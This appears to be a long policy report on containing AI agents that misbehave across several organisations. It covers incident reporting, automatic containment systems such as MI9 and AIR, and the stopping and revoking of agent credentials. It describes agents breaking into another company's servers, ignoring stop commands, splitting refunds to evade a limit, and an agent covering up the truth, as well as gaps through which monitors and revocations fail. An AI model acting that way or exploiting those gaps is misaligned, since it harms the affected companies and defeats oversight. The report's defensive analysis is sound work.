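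The Frontier Model Forum prefers to keep mandatory reporting narrow and leave near-misses to voluntary sharing, because many minor reports could hide the serious ones. Its members would have to write the reports, so narrow rules would also save them work. But incidents are hard to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the US cyber reporting law of 2022 still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. Even so, any reasonable definition would include agents breaking into another company.

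The refund agents would probably fall outside every rule in the table, because the retailers do not develop frontier models and handling refunds is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that agents and openly available models urgently need independent incident reporting as well. It cites researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No large developer could report such a worm, because it would not use a large developer's service.

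### Speed and confidentiality

In July the agents took about half a day to spread across Hugging Face's servers. A coordinator could easily spend that long reading a report, checking it and finding the right phone numbers. This is a good reason not to make anyone wait for a coordinator before stopping an agent, and neither Hugging Face nor UK AISI waited for one.

The coordinator's work would come afterwards. Even a slow coordinator could have made a difference in the six days between Hugging Face cutting off the agents and OpenAI ending the runs. It would help if the first report could be very short, giving only the time, the account or address involved and what the agent did. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports when companies are expected to know the cause already.

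Even a short warning can expose a customer's data, a trade secret or a weakness that an attacker could use. Sharing centres deal with this by removing names, which works for a general warning about a faulty model update, but the payment provider has to know whose refunds to hold. The coordinator would therefore need agreements letting it name a retailer to the few companies that have to act, while everyone else gets an anonymous version.

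Without such agreements, individual employees take the risk. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the July incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Whoever is right, the firings may make engineers hesitate to share alarming findings with outsiders.

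### Liability

On 16 November, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards led to the attack on Hugging Face. Any developer's lawyer will notice that a frank report to a coordinator could later become evidence against the client. Slides from the AI Incident Database, which NIST published after its workshop, call the collection of data on accidents and malfunctions "politically challenging" for this reason. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance of companies burying investigators' findings to avoid creating proof of negligence.

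GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Trout and colleagues want governments to adjust the rules on which documents a company must hand over in court. Both changes would make developers more willing to talk, but an affected party may need the same documents to claim compensation. A fair compromise might keep the first warning from being used in court but allow the underlying logs to be used. The developer could then call the coordinator without weakening its legal position, and Hugging Face could still find out what happened.

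### Cross-border requests and competing coordinators

An Australian response team cannot order a company in California to stop an agent, even one that has broken into the Medicare portal. It can ask its American counterpart to pass on a request, and response teams already have regional networks for this, including APCERT in the Asia-Pacific. That should be enough when the developer wants to help, as it has good reason to once it learns its agent is inside a foreign government's system. A request would be of little use if the developer ignored it or if anyone could download the model. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar limit, as all six of its members are American companies or belong to one.

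If every candidate accepted the role, the incident would have too many coordinators. The retailer's insurer would send one team and the supplier's insurer another, while the developer talked to the Forum and several regulators asked for notices. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) advise European companies to check each AI system against four sets of notification rules: the AI Act, the data protection law GDPR, and the cybersecurity laws NIS2 and DORA. They also count at least four owners of an AI incident within one company, and warn that "without clarity, no one responds". Coordinators could fail in the same way, each assuming that another has warned the supplier.

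Merging the reporting rules would only partly help. The federal FRONTIER bill would override the incident reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post from July. Developers would have fewer forms to fill in, but a single set of rules would not by itself provide a coordinator. The post also warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the states' rules might remain overridden with nothing in their place.

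More simply, the possible coordinators could agree that whoever receives the first report stays in charge until another body formally takes over. An insurer might start, then hand the incident to CISA after learning that a hospital uses the same model. Every company would know whom to call, and the agreement would not need a new law. But the coordinator could still only ask companies to act. If a payment provider decided the evidence was too weak to justify holding its merchants' refunds, the coordinator could send more evidence or complain to a regulator, but the agents would keep issuing refunds in the meantime.

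## The case for automatic containment

While the payment provider decides whether to trust the evidence, the refund agent keeps paying claims. If it settles one every 20 seconds, it will settle 90 in the half hour that staff at three companies might need to reach one another by telephone. At £240 a claim, that is £21,600. Software could check each payment against a limit in a fraction of a second. Supporters of automatic containment therefore want software to make the first stop, under rules the companies agreed in advance, and people to decide what happens next.

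OpenAI's slow response in July supports them. The company now gives its staff 30 minutes to check a severe alert, but the retailer would still lose its 90 refunds in that time.

### CISA's alert about attackers who use AI

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, makes a similar argument about speed, but it concerns attackers who use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the attackers' software, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, relies on familiar techniques but works faster and against more targets. The alert does not cover a company's own agent going wrong, which was the subject of the October practices reported in Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

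CISA advises organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". A person still starts each action but doesn't have to wait for permission. This advice is more modest than the headline of Eddy's article, which describes the alert as a call for faster containment.

The FBI goes further in *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide from the 90-day Countershift campaign, which Mboizi (2026) describes in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*. The FBI asks organisations to identify containment actions that software can carry out by itself under preset conditions. The guide cites one firm's finding that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move beyond the first system they reached. Another firm found that the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated led to data theft within 72 minutes.

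These figures show that ordinary approvals can take too long, but they apply only partly to a failing agent. Cutting off an intruder usually interrupts little that the organisation wants. Even while the refund agent is failing, though, many of its payments may go to customers who are owed them, so an automatic stop has to be more selective.

### MI9 and its four levels of containment

Wang, Singhal and colleagues proposed a graded response in *MI9* (2025). Most of them worked in model risk management at Barclays. They point out that abruptly stopping a trading agent can leave a bank exposed halfway through a trade.

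Adapters in the agent's software send MI9 an event whenever the agent sets a goal, calls a tool, sends a message or starts a sub-agent to handle part of the task. MI9 checks the order of these events against rules, for example that a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the request. It also checks whether the agent's permissions still suit its current goal, and compares the agent's behaviour with what is normal for that goal.

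A controller combines the results with a score for the agent's risk. The score covers twelve capabilities, such as planning, learning from results and remembering earlier sessions, each rated from 0 to 3. The total, divided by the maximum of 36, places the agent in one of four tiers, and an agent in a higher tier gets a stricter response to the same violation. The controller then chooses a level of containment:

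| Level | What changes | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The agent continues, but people approve risky decisions | A clerk approves the larger refunds |
| Planning intervention | The agent finishes its current task and cannot plan another until someone reviews it | The agent completes the open claim and stops |
| Tool restriction | The agent loses some tools or gets read-only versions | The agent can look up orders but cannot pay |
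| Execution isolation | The agent moves to a controlled environment where tools return realistic but false results | The agent issues refunds that go nowhere while investigators watch |

MI9 shuts an agent down completely only if these levels fail. Planning intervention suits a trading agent that has to finish a trade. With the refund agent, it might allow the last of three £80 payments because that payment belongs to the current task, while tool restriction would stop the payment.

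MI9 also records each permission that one agent passes to another, including who granted it and when it expires. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent for damaged kettles and lets it issue refunds. If MI9 takes the payment tool away from the refund agent, it can also cancel the sub-agent's permission so that the sub-agent doesn't keep issuing refunds. If the sub-agent breaks a rule, MI9 can monitor the refund agent more closely, since that agent delegated the work.

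This works for permissions that the retailer granted. The supplier's agent gets its permission to book vans from the supplier, so the retailer's copy of MI9 could show that forty returns had gone to that agent but could not cancel the collections.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios. It detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts, compared with 11.6% for the better of two existing monitoring tools. The blocking rate matters more for containment. At MI9's rates, the retailer would know about nearly every split refund but still pay about four in ten. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and scored the results, so the figures are weak evidence about real agents. The researchers did not test MI9 across separate companies, and they acknowledge that it has blind spots where an outside service hides an agent's reasoning.

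### AIR and the agent that repairs its own mistakes

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, give the agent itself most of the work. Someone writes a rule in three parts: a trigger, which is the use of a particular tool; a check, which describes the incident in ordinary language; and a remedy. For the refund agent, a rule might work like this:

1. **Detection.** The agent pays a refund, which triggers the rule. The agent then looks at the order and its own recent actions to judge whether the refunds exceed £100 without a clerk's approval.
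2. **Containment.** If they do, the agent follows the remedy, perhaps by cancelling payments that have not yet gone through.
3. **Recovery.** The agent corrects the order record and confirms that nothing else is wrong. AIR then ends the original task.
4. **A rule against recurrence.** The agent describes the risky pattern and writes a new rule, which AIR applies to future plans. The next time the agent plans to split a refund, AIR blocks the payment before it happens.

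The researchers tested this on three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. A coding agent received risky requests such as copying sensitive files. A household agent worked in a simulated home, where it might pour coffee over a switched-on television. A browser agent faced phishing emails and similar traps. The agents often refused or failed the tasks, so the success rates cover only the tasks that led to an incident.

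| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | New rule prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 | All 122 that could be repaired | 535 |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

On average, checking for an incident and responding to it took 17 to 38 seconds in total, faster than anyone could respond by telephone. Writing the new rule took another 36 to 94 seconds. The checks also made safe tasks take 1.40 to 1.44 times as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing this delay by running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent.

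In a further test, the researchers removed the written remedies and let the agents work out their own. The share of successful repairs fell by 11 percentage points for the household agent and 21 for the browser agent, and responses took about 30% longer. This is the best evidence for agreeing on a response in advance, because agents that have just made a mistake seem to benefit from instructions.

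The results are less encouraging for harm that has already happened. The researchers treated the damage as irreversible in 18 of the coding agent's 25 risk categories, including posting sensitive files online. AIR checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, so in these cases it could mainly prevent a repeat.

AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own conduct. That may work for an honest mistake, but an agent that split refunds to get around a limit might also decide that the check doesn't apply. The agent needs its tools to make repairs, so it can't cancel the pending payments if the identity service has already revoked its credentials. The researchers tested only single agents, so they didn't test whether one company's response might interfere with another's.

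### Agents that work for different organisations

Neither design has been through a test with several companies, but an October 2026 study comes closer to those conditions. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, put each agent in a separate environment with its own documents, tools and credentials. Each agent represented a different person or organisation and could reach the others only by message. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, which ranged from legal work to security incidents and contract negotiations. They identified 20 types of failure in four categories:

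| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent never contacts another that has the document it needs |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | Two agents file records that contradict each other |
| Verification | 4 | An agent notices a contradiction and carries on |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent reveals its client's confidential price limit |

The researchers say that their claims concern which failures occur, not how common they are. They do give some narrower counts. In the contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements missed terms that could have benefited one side without hurting the other. They also found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. If the refund agent told the supplier's agent that a clerk had approved a return, the supplier's agent would probably accept it.

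Agents did verify one another's work when the procedure required it. In a software release test, an automatic comparison rejected the first version of a model and allowed the release only after later versions matched. This supports applying automatic rules at the point where an action is carried out, such as a rule in a payment system that blocks large refunds without proof of a clerk's approval.

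Containment can fail when the wrong agent has authority over it. In one simulated security incident, a lead agent had ordered the isolation of a machine called vpn-gw-1. An analyst agent had records showing that the suspicious activity came from vpn-gw-2, and that vpn-gw-1 had only been renewing a certificate. It explained this and asked the lead to isolate vpn-gw-2 instead. The lead, which had private instructions to cover up the truth, replied, "I cannot authorize changing the lead desk's containment target." The analyst recorded its objection, but the order did not change.

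If a rule had let the analyst isolate a machine whenever its records matched an agreed pattern, the lead could not have prevented the isolation. But a mistaken or dishonest agent could do harm with the same power, especially as the other agents would be unlikely to check its claims. A safer rule might let the analyst isolate one machine for fifteen minutes and alert a person at each company.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

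A manufacturer recalls a batch of kettles, and hundreds of customers ask for refunds on the same morning. An automatic rule that counts refunds can't easily distinguish this from a runaway agent. The retailer would know about the recall, but the payment provider might not.

Xiao and colleagues reported no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35. Even 85 completed tasks would be too few to settle the matter, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a retailer with 1,000 refunds a day might face 35 wrongful stops daily. Rules that an AI model writes need particular care. When the researchers had GPT-5 write AIR's rules, some were so broad that they made false alarms more likely. After an incident, for example, a refund agent might write a rule against paying twice on one order,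 which would block the second refund to a customer who returned two items from the same order on different days.

Wang and colleagues claim that MI9's check on the order of steps will never halt legitimate work. This seems too strong, because if a clerk approves a refund by telephone and nobody records it, the software will find no approval and treat a proper payment as a violation.

Each organisation that uses MI9 sets its own thresholds. In the researchers' example for an investment bank, a trading agent gets extra monitoring when it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, and goes into isolation when a position exceeds 150% of its limit. This is reasonable inside one bank, but companies that share an agent may want different thresholds, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent before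 a person can look, and *C* the cost of a wrongful stop. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If half an hour of faulty refunds would cost the retailer £1,800 and a needless pause would cost it £200, the retailer should stop the agent whenever the probability of a fault is above 10%. The supplier might lose £150 in wasted van trips from a fault and £50 from a needless pause, so its threshold would be 25%. The payment provider may lose almost nothing from faulty refunds, so if stopping them risks annoying a customer, it will want to be nearly certain of a fault first.

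The retailer should therefore set the threshold for its own refunds, even if the payment provider enforces it. It could ask the provider to add up all refunds on an order and, if the total exceeds £100, hold them unless a clerk has approved them. This would catch the three payments of £80 without relying on an AI model's judgement.

### Stopping another company's agent

The payment provider can hold refunds on its own system without touching the retailer's agent, and the supplier can refuse new returns. Hugging Face similarly cut off OpenAI's agents, although it could not end their runs. Companies already have good reason to keep this kind of control over their own systems, but a contract may limit when they use it.

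Letting the payment provider's software pause the agent on the retailer's platform is a bigger step. The retailer would have to agree beforehand and might want to limit the pause to one tool or a short time. Outsiders could also abuse the arrangement. For example, a competitor that learned the threshold could send enough false claims to trigger a pause on the busiest Saturday of the year. Wang and colleagues recognise that MI9's own controls could become a target and need testing against attackers.

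A stop at one company can also confuse the agents at another. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents in current systems have no way to tell a pending request from a deadlock. If the retailer's agent stops in the middle of a return, the supplier's agent might keep asking for a reply or book the van anyway. An automatic stop should therefore notify the other companies of the time of the pause and the reviewer's name.

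### Who pays for a wrongful stop

If the payment provider wrongly holds refunds on the day of the recall, the retailer has to deal with angry customers and may owe some of them compensation. MI9 and AIR leave open who should bear this cost, and the thresholds above depend heavily on the answer. A provider that has to pay for every mistake will hardly ever stop an agent, but if its merchants always bear the cost, it may stop agents at the slightest sign of trouble.

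A sensible compromise would protect a provider from liability if it follows the agreed rule and pauses refunds only briefly. The provider would be liable if it ignored the rule or kept the refunds on hold after the retailer had shown they were genuine. The retailer would then bear the cost of a false alarm under a threshold it chose itself, and the provider would bear the cost of a slow review. This would not help the supplier, which may lose money from a pause without having agreed to the threshold.

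### Automatic steps that people can reverse

Supporters can answer many of these objections by proposing to limit automatic action to steps that are easy to undo. Software could hold a refund for half an hour while a person decides whether to cancel it and accuse the customer of fraud. If the alarm was false, most customers would never notice the delay.

The FBI recommends a similar division for intrusions. It advises organisations to start with narrow, reversible protections and set a time to review each one. It leaves any step that could interrupt an essential service to the person with authority over that service, who should name a deputy and write down beforehand the conditions for taking the service offline. The FBI also suggests testing whether an automatic protection takes effect, notifies someone and can be undone by the person responsible. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive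 frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Eichenbaum, an executive at the security company ColorTokens, who summed up the campaign's point about speed as deciding in advance who has authority and giving them the means to use it.

However, whether an action can be reversed depends on how long it lasts. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, an agent for an online marketplace noticed that a buyer and a seller had given different tracking numbers for a parcel. It correctly refused to pay the seller, but then held the buyer's $428 when it should have refunded the money. A hold like this is harmless for an hour, but after a month the buyer has in effect lost the money.

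Stopping some agents causes harm straight away. Pausing one that orders medicines could leave a hospital ward without supplies, even if someone restarts it an hour later. The FBI notes that a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some industrial and safety systems. In such a mode, the hospital's agent might continue with routine orders while a pharmacist approves anything unusual.

Waiting for a person is also a problem if nobody answers. Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told Zurier that whoever gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the supply. The rule should therefore specify what happens if the deputy doesn't answer either. The refund agent's payments can stay on hold until the shop opens. The hospital needs someone on call all night, or an agent that can't place unusual orders after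 the pharmacist goes home.

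## What containment requires when several companies hold the controls

Whoever responds to the alarm still has to choose what to stop. For the refund agent, the choices range from pausing a single claim to withdrawing the model from every customer who uses it. No single company can do all of these things. Containment also involves more than stopping the agent, because payments and van bookings may continue without it.

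### Nine ways to stop an agent

The table lists the main actions from narrowest to widest. The speeds are rough estimates for companies that have prepared, and products differ.

| Action | Who can take it | How fast it works | What it leaves running | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a task | Agent platform, or the retailer through the platform | Seconds | Other claims, and requests the agent has already sent | The customer who made the claim |
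| End a session | Agent platform or retailer | Seconds | Credentials, queued work and perhaps sub-agents | Customers with open claims, who may have to start again |
| Make tools read-only | Retailer, platform or the company that runs the tool | Seconds to minutes | The agent's conversations and lookups | Customers with a genuine refund due |
| Revoke credentials | Identity service, or whichever company issued them | Seconds, or until they expire if services don't check for cancellations | Requests already accepted, and credentials from other companies | Any other software that shares the credentials |
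| Block network access | Whoever runs the agent's machines; other companies can block its traffic to them | Minutes | Work that other companies have accepted | Other applications on the same connection |
| Freeze queued work | Payment provider for refunds, supplier for collections | Minutes after someone reaches that company | The agent, which may add to the queue | Customers with genuine claims in the queue |
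| Stop sub-agents | Platform for the retailer's, supplier for its own | Seconds with a list of them, longer if someone has to find them | Work they have passed on | Other tasks that share a sub-agent |
| Suspend the API account | Cloud host, or the model developer if the retailer buys directly | Minutes to hours, since staff have to check the request | Queued refunds, the supplier's agent and any valid credentials | All the retailer's applications that use the account |
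| Withdraw a model version | Model developer, and the cloud hosts that serve copies | Hours to days | Downloaded copies, and everything the agents have set in motion | Every customer whose agent relies on that version |

A pause or cancel button, the obvious first choice, may not stop the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found none in which pausing, cancelling and timing out reliably held back the agent's actions. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), an unsigned draft playbook for responders, treats a stop command typed to the agent as only a request. In one incident behind this advice, an agent kept deleting emails despite repeated stop commands until its user killed the process on the machine.

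Making tools read-only works well when the agent's answers are harmless but its actions are not. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests it for agents that misuse their tools, along with human approval for high-impact actions and new credentials. With read-only tools, the refund agent could still tell customers where their orders are, but it could also promise refunds that the retailer might have to honour.

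Sub-agents can keep working after the agent that started them has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which the main agent signals its sub-agents to stop when it stops. They also recommend a time limit on each sub-agent and a cap on how many can run at once, in case the signal fails. A platform that kills the main agent abruptly might prevent it from sending the signal, so it would be safer for the platform to keep its own list of sub-agents and stop them directly.

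The two widest actions, suspending an account and withdrawing a model, do little about work that has already reached other companies. Suspending the retailer's API account would not cancel queued refunds, and if the retailer runs its fraud checks on the same account, it would lose them during the incident. Withdrawing a model is slow even for a company that controls everything. In July, OpenAI took ten days from its alert to shut down the last version.

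### Requests already on their way

The effect of a stop depends on how far each refund has got. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that revoking a credential does not cancel a request that another service has already received. If the refund agent has not yet sent its request, revocation prevents the payment. If the payment provider has the request, only the provider can cancel it. Once the money has reached the customer, the retailer has to ask for it back. Nobody can recall private data that the agent has already sent out.

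Sometimes nobody knows which stage a refund has reached. The platform may send a request and get no answer because the connection failed. Revoking the agent's permission prevents a second attempt, but the platform still doesn't know whether the first one worked. Zhou and Zhang advise asking the service about the original request and treating the payment as possibly made until it answers. Ordinary software would resend the request with the same reference number, so the payment provider could recognise a duplicate. An agent might instead change its plan, for example by splitting the sum or issuing store credit, and the provider would treat this as a new request.

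*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that looks successful to the operator. The operator cancels a task at another company and gets a success message, then revokes the original credential and sees its own process end. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, so a remote worker can still turn a reservation into a real action. In the refund case, the retailer's screens might all show that the agent has stopped while the supplier's system confirms van slots that the agent reserved an hour earlier.

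In their tests, which involved no real providers, such a late action went through when the operator had only cancelled the task or withdrawn the permission at its source. The action failed once the receiving system had installed its own block. The retailer therefore needs the payment provider and the supplier to act too, even if it has completely stopped its own agent.

Reversing an agent's actions is a separate task and usually takes longer. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation cannot by itself undo a commitment its agent has made to another organisation. It needs cooperation, a dispute process or the courts, all of which work at human speed. They recommend clearance periods, during which either side can cancel a transaction before it becomes final. The retailer might hold refunds for a day for its own protection, which would have the same effect.

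Public information about agents rarely explains clearly how to undo their actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts about agents, some of them research papers, and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in only two. Another 38 covered it partially, often without saying which effects were reversible. The products may have controls that their makers have not described, but a retailer choosing an agent would have to ask about them.

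### Cancellations that arrive but do not take effect

Suppose the retailer cancels the agent's credentials and the payment provider confirms receipt. The agent may still be able to pay. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages, which here would be:

1. The identity service records the cancellation.
2. It puts a notice in a queue to send.
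3. The payment provider's receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning every checkpoint through which the agent can reach the payment system, starts to refuse the credential.
6. No refund gets through any of those gateways during a set period of observation.

The researchers built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed cancellations to four of the gateways. They then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every cancellation, so the sender got a success response. Of the 225 test calls in the whole system, 112 went to the four disconnected gateways, which let all of them through. That share is almost half because the researchers had cut off half the gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The test does show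 that a receipt can accurately confirm delivery of a cancellation while the agent keeps working.

A test with a live agent gave a similar result. When revocation worked normally, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When a cancellation was stuck at the fourth stage, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times. The retailer should therefore ask the payment provider when its system began refusing the credential, rather than whether it received the message.

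### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The refund agent starts making 20 wrong payments a minute. At the same moment, it passes a task to the supplier's agent, which books five unnecessary collections a minute. The supplier's agent uses a temporary credential, called a token, that lasts 60 minutes.

The retailer notices the wrong payments after four minutes and takes two more to decide to stop the agent. The stop works at once, so the agent has made 6 × 20 = 120 wrong payments. If nobody contacts the supplier, its agent continues until the token expires and makes 60 × 5 = 300 bookings. If the retailer calls the supplier as soon as it has made its decision, it takes 10 minutes to reach someone who can act and one more minute for that person to revoke the token. The supplier's agent then stops at minute 17, after 17 × 5 = 85 bookings.

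| | Refund agent | Supplier's agent | Total wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contacts the supplier | 120, stops at minute 6 | 300, stops at minute 60 | 420 |
| The retailer reaches the supplier after 10 minutes | 120, stops at minute 6 | 85, stops at minute 17 | 205 |

In the first row, most of the wrong actions happen after the retailer has stopped its own agent. The general rule is that each path stays open for the time it takes to detect the failure, decide to act, contact the company that controls the path and revoke the permission, all added together. If a path starts when the failure does, the number of wrong actions on it is

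*N* = *r* × min(*L*, *t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>contact</sub> + *t*<sub>revoke</sub>),

where *r* is the number of actions per minute and *L* is how long the credential lasts if nobody renews it. For the supplier's agent, the four times are 4 + 2 + 10 + 1 = 17 minutes. For the retailer's own agent, contact and revocation take almost no time. Any requests still in a queue when the revocation takes effect come on top.

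Late detection prolongs the failure on every path, so noticing it one minute earlier would prevent 25 wrong actions, while reaching the supplier one minute earlier would prevent only five. Fast contact matters more as the number of companies grows. If the retailer had passed the same task to three suppliers and called them one after another, the suppliers would stop at minutes 17, 27 and 37, after 405 bookings in total. If three people called at once, the total would be 255. But faster calls help only after someone has noticed the failure, and in July OpenAI took far longer to detect the problem than to begin stopping the runs.

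The supplier could also limit the damage without waiting for a call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two ways. A service can check each token with its issuer at every use, which delays every transaction, or tokens can expire after about five minutes, so that agents have to keep renewing them. If the supplier issued five-minute tokens and renewed them only when the retailer's platform confirmed that the task was still open, the token issued at minute 5 would be the last, and the agent would stop at minute 10 after 50 bookings. This would work better than the telephone call, although an outage at the retailer's platform would also stop genuine collections.

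*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of actions instead of the time, since a fast agent can do a lot of harm in five minutes. A token good for 40 bookings would stop the supplier's agent at minute 8. The supplier would have to choose the number carefully, because a limit that suits a quiet day might block customers after a product recall.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, propose time-to-contain as one measure of an agent's security. When several companies are involved, a single figure could mislead. The retailer could truthfully report a time of six minutes while vans were still setting out, so it should measure the time separately for each path.

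The totals also give payments and bookings equal weight, although a wrong payment may cost the retailer £80 and a wrong booking may cost the supplier a few pounds if someone cancels it before the van leaves. If the payment provider held every refund for half an hour, it could still cancel all 120 payments at minute 6, and calling the supplier would be more urgent.

### The Japanese approach and unnecessary shutdowns

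With 20 wrong payments a minute, it is tempting to switch off everything. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns against this habit in the approach book it published in January 2026. It assesses AI systems by observability, meaning how well people can follow what the system is doing and why, and controllability, meaning how precisely they can limit the effects. The first mainly helps with detection and analysis, the second with containment and recovery. Together they give four situations:

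| | People can control the system | People cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **People can observe it** | Ideal: they isolate the faulty part and keep the rest running | Limited control: they see the problem but cannot intervene |
| **People cannot observe it** | Limited observation: they can't find the cause, so they stop too much | Unmanaged: they can neither understand the problem nor stop it |

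The institute wants organisations to design systems so that responders can stop the smallest faulty part. For agents, it wants responders to be able to switch off calls to outside services, individual software modules and writes to memory separately. In the better version of its call-centre case, monitoring software notices that someone has altered the list of frequently asked questions that led to the false promise of free returns. The system switches to a backup list and keeps answering customers.

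The same agent can fall into different boxes of the table for different companies. The agent platform might be close to the ideal for the refund agent, since it can see and pause each step. The retailer can stop the agent but may not know why it split the refunds. The payment provider can see and hold the payments but doesn't know the agent's reasons for them. For the retailer, the supplier's agent is unmanaged. A single assessment of the whole refund system would hide these differences, so each company should fill in the table for each part it depends on.

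In the longer term, the institute proposes an AI system called an "Incident Judge" that would work out the likely cause of a failure and choose the smallest containment step that would be sufficient. The system would need a list of the parts it can stop and an up-to-date record, supplied by the developers and providers, of every model, dataset, tool and agent. The institute also proposes a common protocol for what to stop, what to isolate and how to recover. These are design ideas without test results. The system could also misidentify the cause, in which case a narrow stop would leave the real fault running.

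Wide shutdowns cause harm, though. Saul writes that companies often improvise containment and that the result can do more damage than the attacker. Shutting down an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it. For example, if the refund agent stops after paying a customer but before updating the order, a clerk may see no refund recorded and pay again.

Revocation can also disrupt unrelated customers. If the supplier's booking agent serves ten other shops and the supplier switches it off because of the retailer's failure, those shops lose their collections too. *VERA* (2026) says a revocation should name the one delegation being withdrawn, leave a shared agent running if it has valid authority from elsewhere, and still reach agents in other organisations that have lost all their authority. The supplier would then cancel only the permission behind the retailer's returns. Zhu and Wang add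 that before the shared agent continues a job that began under the cancelled permission, the system has to confirm that another valid permission covers the same job. Otherwise the agent could finish the retailer's bookings in another shop's name.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests narrowing an agent's authority when ending it would cause a significant loss. The refund agent might keep the right to pay claims under £20, for instance.

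Responders can reasonably start with the narrowest action that is certain to stop the harm, then narrow it further as they learn more. In the worked example, that would mean blocking all payments by the agent, even though some customers are owed money. Blocking only the split refunds might be enough, but if it isn't, another 20 wrong payments will go out every minute.

### In-Q-Tel's short-term containment plan

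Responders who have never discussed these choices will struggle to make them in two minutes. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends having a written plan before using an AI system. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) explains that AI systems are so complicated that finding out why one failed can take weeks. The short-term containment plan covers what to do with the system during those weeks.

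The cause may stay uncertain even longer. Microsoft warns that a failure can result from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's situation and the material the system looked up. An investigation may narrow down these factors without finding one defect that caused the failure. If the retailer planned to restart the agent only after finding the bug, the agent might stay off permanently, or somebody under pressure might restart it without a plan.

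Brennen also lists nine topics for an organisation's incident response policy, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce and verify an incident, how to keep a reliable record of who handled the evidence, and when to watch a system instead of stopping it. In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 found that 95% involved no attacker. Most of those incidents predate modern agents, but the figure is a good reason to write a plan that works when there is no attacker.

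For the refund agent, the plan might have clerks handle claims above £50 for up to three weeks while the agent answers questions but cannot make payments. It should name the person who may accept the disruption from a wider stop. Saul recommends basing this authority on the effect on the business as well as the technical severity. A shift manager might then be able to pause refunds for an hour but need a director's approval to close the returns service. The plan would also have to cover the supplier. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sharing an environment agree beforehand on a joint response to data leaks, and the same makes sense for wrong payments and bookings.

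A plan like this takes a few pages and requires no special technology, so even a retailer with 30 employees could write one. But it can easily go out of date. If the retailer gives the agent a new tool in March, following a plan written in January may leave that tool running.

### Evidence that a hasty stop destroys

Whether investigators can find the cause depends on how someone stops the agent. Its recent instructions, intermediate results and plans may exist only in the running process. If the platform kills the process, investigators can lose this material, which is their best evidence of whether a customer's message or the agent's own reasoning led to the split refunds.

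AI Investigations proposes a ladder of four steps and advises responders to take the first one that stops the harm:

1. Revoke the agent's access at the services it uses. The agent keeps running but cannot act on them.
2. Disconnect the agent from the network.
3. Suspend the process, which freezes it with its memory intact.
4. Kill the process and accept the loss of evidence.

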